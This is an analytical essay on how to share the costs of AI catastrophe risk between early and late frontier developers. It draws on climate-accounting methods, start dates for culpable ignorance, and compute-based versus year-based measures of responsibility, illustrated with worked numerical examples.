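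Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make companies pay extra damages if they had taken no reasonable steps to discover the harm they did, or had never hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had hired none might have to pay out of their own pockets. He doubts this would be enough, and wants a law that makes developers investigate before any harm occurs. In a cost-sharing scheme, the equivalent would be to count each company's work from the year a reasonable investigation would have found the risk, whether or not the company carried one out, so that it would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

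### One date or a gradual scale

All these tests produce a date on which the excuse ends completely, but people usually learn of a danger gradually. Ramakrishnan, for example, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that highly dangerous AI capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article he says that they are now emerging, but nobody could name the day that became true.

A scheme could instead count older work for less. Countries could agree on a yearly discount rate, though they would struggle to agree on a separate weight for every year. In their first estimate, Mitchell and colleagues reduced the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide by 2% for each year further back it was emitted, because recent emissions do more damage and people are now more certain about that damage. They also kept the 1989 cut-off, so earlier emissions still counted for nothing. In the later version,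 Robinson and colleagues justified a similar reduction by the damage alone and dealt with ignorance only through the cut-off. This is clearer, because when one discount reflects both damage and ignorance, nobody can tell how much of it is an excuse.

A gradual scale would make the exact year less important. Under a sharp cut-off, a company that finished training a model on 31 December might owe nothing for it, while a rival that finished the next day owed the full amount. With a scale, they would owe nearly the same, and neither would have much reason to pay lawyers to argue over a few weeks.

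It would be better for the weight to depend on how hard the danger was to discover than on how probable people thought the harm was at the time. The weight could be low when a developer would have had to find a talk at a small conference, and high once newspapers had widely reported the same argument. If the weight equaled the perceived probability, a 5% risk would count for only 5%. That can't be right, because a person who drops a brick off a roof with a 5% chance of hitting someone below is not 95% innocent.

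Defenders of a sharp date can reply that the duty to take care begins at a particular point. Under Hand's rule, a precaution becomes a duty once the expected harm it would prevent exceeds the burden of taking it. That point comes sooner for a model that could do more damage, so a company training the largest models might lose its excuse years before one training small models. The date could then depend on a model's size as well as on the state of knowledge.

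### Records that would settle the date

The best evidence of what a company knew is in its own files. The most useful documents would be risk assessments from before a training run, test results the company never published, and objections from staff and the replies they got. An email in which an executive calls the danger real is evidence of belief. Budgets would help too, because they can show that the company refused to pay for an investigation staff had asked for, which is evidence of culpable ignorance.

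Lawsuits have already made some of this evidence public, including the 2015 emails between Altman and Musk. In another case, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged part in his death. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If the case goes to trial, the company's internal messages could show who is right.

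Ramakrishnan points out that victims have more reason to investigate a company's internal discussions when they have to prove it was careless. Under strict liability they can often win without doing so, although the hope of punitive damages still gives them some reason to investigate. A bill like the Future of Life Institute's would therefore make it easier for victims to get compensation, but might leave the public knowing less about what developers knew and when.

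He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had responded to a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. He found none. In every case he found, the developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions, and a company that took precautions against something must have thought it might happen. However, these cases are about harm to individual users, and a company might plead ignorance more readily after a new kind of catastrophe.

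If Butt is right that ignorance is a poor excuse for those who would have carried on anyway, then records of what a company did after it learned of the danger could also count against its earlier work. Bowman takes the same view of early emitters. Caney objects that it is unfair to treat people as if they had acted wrongly when they never had the chance to act rightly. Bowman answers that they did cause the harm, and that evidence of what people would have done is seldom this good. If Bowman is right, a 2023 memo showing that a company knew of the danger and carried on could make it responsible for work it did in 2012.

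A company that never discussed the risk would have very little to hand over. For a related problem, Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, courts might presume the developer was careless unless it proves otherwise. A cost-sharing scheme could likewise presume that every frontier developer knew of the risk from, say, 2016, and let any company argue for a later date by disclosing its records. A company that had honestly looked for the danger and found nothing would then have good reason to publish how it looked.

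## How the date shifts costs between early and late entrants

In climate accounting, the choice of start date has a large effect on what some countries pay and a surprisingly small effect on what others pay.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*, Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026) found that the 42 developed countries in Annex I of the UN climate treaty accounted for 49 to 51% of greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, but only 36 to 39% of those since 1990. Developed countries' emissions have been falling since about 1990, while those of China and many other developing countries have grown very fast. If countries divided the whole cost of climate change by emissions since 1990, developing countries would pay 61 to 64% of it, although they released only about half of the emissions since 1850.

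The exact start year matters less the further back it is. Starting in 1950 instead of 1850 lowers the developed countries' share only slightly, because developing countries' emissions grew fastest in the past 50 years. Counting only carbon dioxide and leaving out deforestation and other changes in land use raises the developed countries' share since 1850 from about half to 62%. Moving the start year from 1850 to 1990 changes their share by about as much.

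Shares of a bill can move less than shares of emissions if the bill also depends on income. Beynon (2023), in *Who Should Pay?*, multiplied the two to work out who should provide climate finance, the money that richer countries give poorer ones to deal with climate change:

score = a country's carbon dioxide emissions since the start year × its national income per person

fair share = a country's score ÷ the total of all countries' scores

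The United States and China each emitted just under 20% of the world's carbon dioxide between 1979 and 2021, but Americans earn about six times as much per person. The American share of the bill is therefore 47% and the Chinese share 8%. The results for three start years are below. Annex II consists of 23 richer Annex I countries that have a formal duty to provide climate finance.

| Start year | Annex II | United States | Germany | United Kingdom | China |
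|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 83% | 50.6% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 1979 | 77% | 46.9% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| 1990 | 76% | 46.3% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 9.1% |

Moving the start date by 90 years lowers the Annex II share by only seven percentage points, because these countries' high incomes keep their scores far above everyone else's. But the increase is large for the countries outside Annex II, whose combined share rises from 17% to 24%. China's share nearly doubles, while Britain's falls by more than two fifths.

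### What to count for AI

AI has no agreed unit for measuring a firm's contribution to risk, comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide for climate change. One could count the compute a firm has used for training, the frontier models it has released, or the years it has spent building them.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure precisely. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph points out that it is "metered, logged and billed", and that cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses a chip. He wants governments to cap the compute used for high-stakes training and make developers buy permits for it, as the European Union does with carbon.

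Christoph also states the main objection himself: "Compute is not harm." Two firms could use the same compute, one for a carefully guarded model and the other for a model that helps people build weapons. He would have independent evaluators set a risk multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same training run. A scheme for past work could use the same multiplier, but someone in 2026 would have to decide how risky a 2016 model had been, usually without safety tests from the time.

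Compute would be only a rough guide to danger even without the problem of safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that compute has limited ability to predict risk because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. The report recommends using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who need a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that counting only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, misses a growing part of the work. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and for running finished models longer before they answer.

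Counting released models avoids some of these difficulties because releases are public. But a count would treat all models alike unless someone first decided which were at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and those near the top of the range used over 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom. A count would also miss a dangerous model that a firm kept for its own use.

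Years of frontier work are the simplest unit to count but the least informative, because a firm would owe the same for a year in which it trained one modest model as for one in which it trained the largest model in the world.

### What old training runs leave behind

Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for thousands of years, while methane lasts only about a decade. Beynon and colleagues note that early methane emissions now have virtually no effect on temperature. It makes sense to charge for old carbon dioxide because it is still doing harm.

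An old AI model poses little danger now, but the methods behind it may still be in use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations may account for most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022. Counting responsibility from 2023 would leave out both.

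Unlike carbon dioxide, these methods didn't have a fixed effect from the start. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that in small experiments a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage at today's scale may be thousands of times larger, but that figure extrapolates the trend far beyond the experiments, and better training data may explain much of the progress instead. If the trend does hold, the method became powerful partly because later firms used it in much bigger training runs, which makes it hard to divide responsibility for the result between the inventors and the firms that paid for those runs.

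Compute would be a poor way to charge for such inventions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier work had. A scheme based on compute would therefore charge Google very little for one of the most important inventions in the field. Algorithms and trained models are easy to share, which is partly why Sastry and colleagues favour compute as a target for regulation. This ease of sharing also makes the most lasting results of early work the hardest to trace.

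Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of an older, stronger one, a method called distillation, so some of the earlier training carries over. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older model called BERT but took only 3% as much compute to train. If a scheme counts only compute, the firm that distilled the model owes very little, even though its model depended on the entire original training run.

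Early work may also have pressured rivals to join a race. OpenAI finished training the first versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 before 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released both, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. But the race is only loosely comparable to carbon in the air, because the rivals could have chosen not to join.

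Some early work is also useful for safety. The researchers who taught the field how to build large models also published those models' failures and some ways to prevent them. A scheme that holds early entrants responsible for the methods they passed on should in fairness give them some credit for this.

### The same date with different measures

Suppose an early entrant, firm E, trains frontier models from 2015 to 2026, and a late entrant, firm L, does so from 2023 to 2026. They use the same amount of compute each year when both are active, and the amount quadruples every year.

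Fourfold annual growth is a cautious figure for the frontier. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. It puts the longer trend since 2010 at 4.4 times a year. Spending by individual firms has grown a little more slowly. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these figures include the cost of running models as well as training them.

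If the scheme counts compute from 2023, each firm's share is 50%. If it counts from 2015, E's share is 50.1%. On a bill of $1 billion, excusing eight years of E's work would save it about $1 million.

The reason is that each year's training uses three times as much compute as all the earlier years put together. E does three quarters of all its computing in 2026 alone, and everything it did before 2023 comes to 0.4% of its total. If *f* is the fraction of E's compute that it used before 2023, then:

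E's share, counting from 2015 = 1 ÷ (2 − *f*)

The faster compute grows, the smaller *f* becomes:

| Yearly growth in compute | Part of E's compute used before 2023 | E's share counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 75% |
| 2% | 64.0% | 73.5% |
| Threefold | 1.2% | 50.3% |
| Fourfold | 0.4% | 50.1% |
| Fivefold | 0.2% | 50.0% |

Shares of responsibility for climate change depend on the start year because emissions grew much more slowly than AI spending has. More than half of the greenhouse gases released since 1850 came before 1990, so leaving them out changes the shares substantially. AI spending has grown so fast that even recent years' totals are small compared with current spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate, it spends as much about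 every four days as it did in all of 2023.

The date can still matter under a compute measure if it is very recent. Suppose L had started only in 2026. E's share would be 57% if the count began in 2023 and 50% if it began in 2026. The date also matters in principle to a firm that left the field early. If E had stopped at the end of 2022, a count from 2023 would excuse it completely, while a count from 2015 would give it only 0.4% of the bill.

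Counting years gives a very different result. E has been active for twelve years and L for four, so E's share is 75% if counting starts in 2015 and 50% if it starts in 2023. On the $1 billion bill, the choice of date moves $250 million from one firm to the other, or half that if the scheme gives equal weight to past contribution and ability to pay. Measuring by compute would give the same shares if compute had never grown, because counting years treats a small training run in 2015 as equal to an enormous one in 2026.

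Counting the number of models released would probably give a result in between. If E released one frontier model a year until 2022, and each firm released two a year after that, E's share would be 67% counting from 2015 and 50% counting from 2023.

Negotiators who can't agree on a date could count the early years at a reduced weight. At a quarter weight, E's eight years before 2023 count as two, so E has six years to L's four, or 60% of the total. Negotiators could also copy the World Resources Institute, which Beynon reports averaged each country's share since 1850 with its share since 1990. E's share is 75% with the early years counted in full and 50% without them, which averages to 62.5%.

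E should therefore argue for counting compute, and L for counting years. If the legislature chose compute, it would hardly matter whether the start date was 2015 or 2023. If it chose years, L would still need the early date, because counting years from 2023 gives the same 50% as counting compute.

### Who pays for the excused part

Someone also has to pay for the harm from the excused work. Suppose the total cost is 100 units. E alone caused 40 before the start date, and each firm caused 30 after it.

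| How the cost is split | E pays | L pays | Left with the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays for all it caused | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Split all 100 by shares since the date | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Split only the later 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Kingston raised this dilemma about the climate. If the firms split everything by their later shares, L pays 50 although it caused only 30, and E pays 50 although it caused 70. If they split only the later 60, L pays the right amount, but the victims bear the other 40.

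Climate schemes that use a start date, such as Baer and colleagues' index, usually split the whole bill by each party's share of emissions after that date. L then pays an extra 20 units to cover E's discount.

Kingston proposes dividing the earlier 40 by another rule, such as ability to pay, but this only partly solves L's problem if the two firms are the only ones paying. If E is three times as rich as L, E pays 30 of the earlier 40 and L pays 10, which brings L's bill to 40. L could reasonably ask why it has to help with E's old costs when thousands of rich companies outside AI don't. The answer has to be that everyone who can afford to contribute should, and then most of the earlier 40 would fall on taxpayers and other companies.

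The numbers in the dilemma also depend on how much harm one thinks early work led to. If harm were proportional to compute, E's work before 2023 would have caused only 0.2 of the 100 units, and it would hardly matter who was held responsible for it. That work could have caused 40 units only if its methods, its published models or the race it helped start did harm far out of proportion to its compute. Anyone who says the start date is very unfair to late entrants must therefore also believe that compute is a bad measure of responsibility for AI.

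Even then, the 40 may not be E's alone. If E published a method in 2017 that became dangerous only when L used it in a huge training run in 2025, both firms contributed to the harm, and L knew much more about the danger when it acted. Climate scientists don't have this difficulty in identifying who emitted a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that assigning liability in AI is nearly infeasible in practice, because responsibility is spread so widely and contributions are hard to trace.

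Nuclear law makes the operator of a power plant liable for an accident, even if a supplier's mistake helped cause it, and this rule is easy for victims to use. If AI law did the same, the firm that ran the harmful model would pay for everything, and nobody would need a start date. But if L ran that model, it would pay for E's contribution as well as its own. Germany and Austria raised a related objection to the Paris Convention, the treaty that set up this rule in much of Europe. They argued that putting the whole risk on the operator was more than a plant could bear and favoured efficiency over justice.

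### Is it fair to charge late entrants more?

E's best argument is that, unlike L, it can plead ignorance. In 2015 nobody knew how far E's methods would go, whereas L opened in 2023, the year of the extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration. L could have stayed out of the business or budgeted for the risk, but it chose to go ahead.

This is a good reason to make L pay for all of the harm it caused, but not for any of E's. Someone who knowingly breaks one window should pay for that window, but not for the two that a neighbour broke by accident. Full notice therefore justifies charging L 30, but not 50. E's plea is also weaker if its founders had warned about the danger from the start, as some real founders had.

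L could also draw on other people's safety research. By 2023 a new company could read about side effects, reward hacking and dozens of other problems that earlier developers had discovered through their own mistakes, so L has less excuse for repeating those mistakes.

A more troublesome advantage is that late entrants can reach an existing level of capability with much less compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell about 50-fold among major developers in roughly two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers. If responsibility were counted by compute, a late entrant that matched an old model with a fiftieth of the operations would bear a fiftieth as much responsibility, even if its model was just as dangerous.

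*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The highest comes from *MIRI's Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is about how little compute followers need to match what others have already done. Epoch AI's article on the subject gives its writer's personal best guess as tenfold, with a likely range of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* warns that a dangerous model might eventually need so little compute that someone could train it on a small, unmonitored cluster. A scheme that charged only for large training runs would then miss it.

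These savings don't help much at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute used to train them, and that amount grew almost 5,000-fold in their data. A late entrant that wants to lead therefore has to use about as much compute as its rivals, and a compute measure would assign it responsibility accordingly. The savings go mainly to firms that follow a year or two behind. Mertens and colleagues also found that companies' own techniques mattered about as much as shared progress in making small models efficient, so L could fairly say that part of its savings came from its own work.

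L, for its part, disputes the idea that it had an easy start. E had eight years to build its customer base, staff and data before anyone asked it to pay for risk. If both firms now owe 50, L has to pay it from four years of business, while E can draw on twelve. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that small companies and start-ups, particularly in poorer countries, may be unable to carry this kind of risk at all.

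Some late entrants also had the published methods but not easy access to the hardware. The World Internet Conference report objects to countries that seek an advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". It isn't a neutral source, because its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, all Chinese companies that build AI models. But a firm that can't buy the best chips has inherited less than one that can.

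Liu and Zhang (2024) argue in *The Start Matters* that counting responsibility for climate change only from the 1990s leaves out emissions going back to the start of industrialisation. They discuss this alongside "grandfathering", which gives the largest future allowances to the countries that emitted most in the past. A government that excused E's early training and then allocated compute permits according to past use would favour E twice. Auctioning the permits, as Christoph suggests, would at least avoid the second advantage.

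A late start date can therefore protect established firms from competition, which gives them good reason to lobby for one. Making L pay for E's old work is a clumsy way to slow the AI race. Having fewer new firms could slow it, which some people worried about AI might welcome, but E would have more to spend on its next model. A charge on new training would discourage both firms equally. A compute-based scheme would come close to being such a charge anyway, because compute grows so fast. At fourfold annual growth, E's training in 2027 would add three times as much to its total as all its earlier training since 2015.
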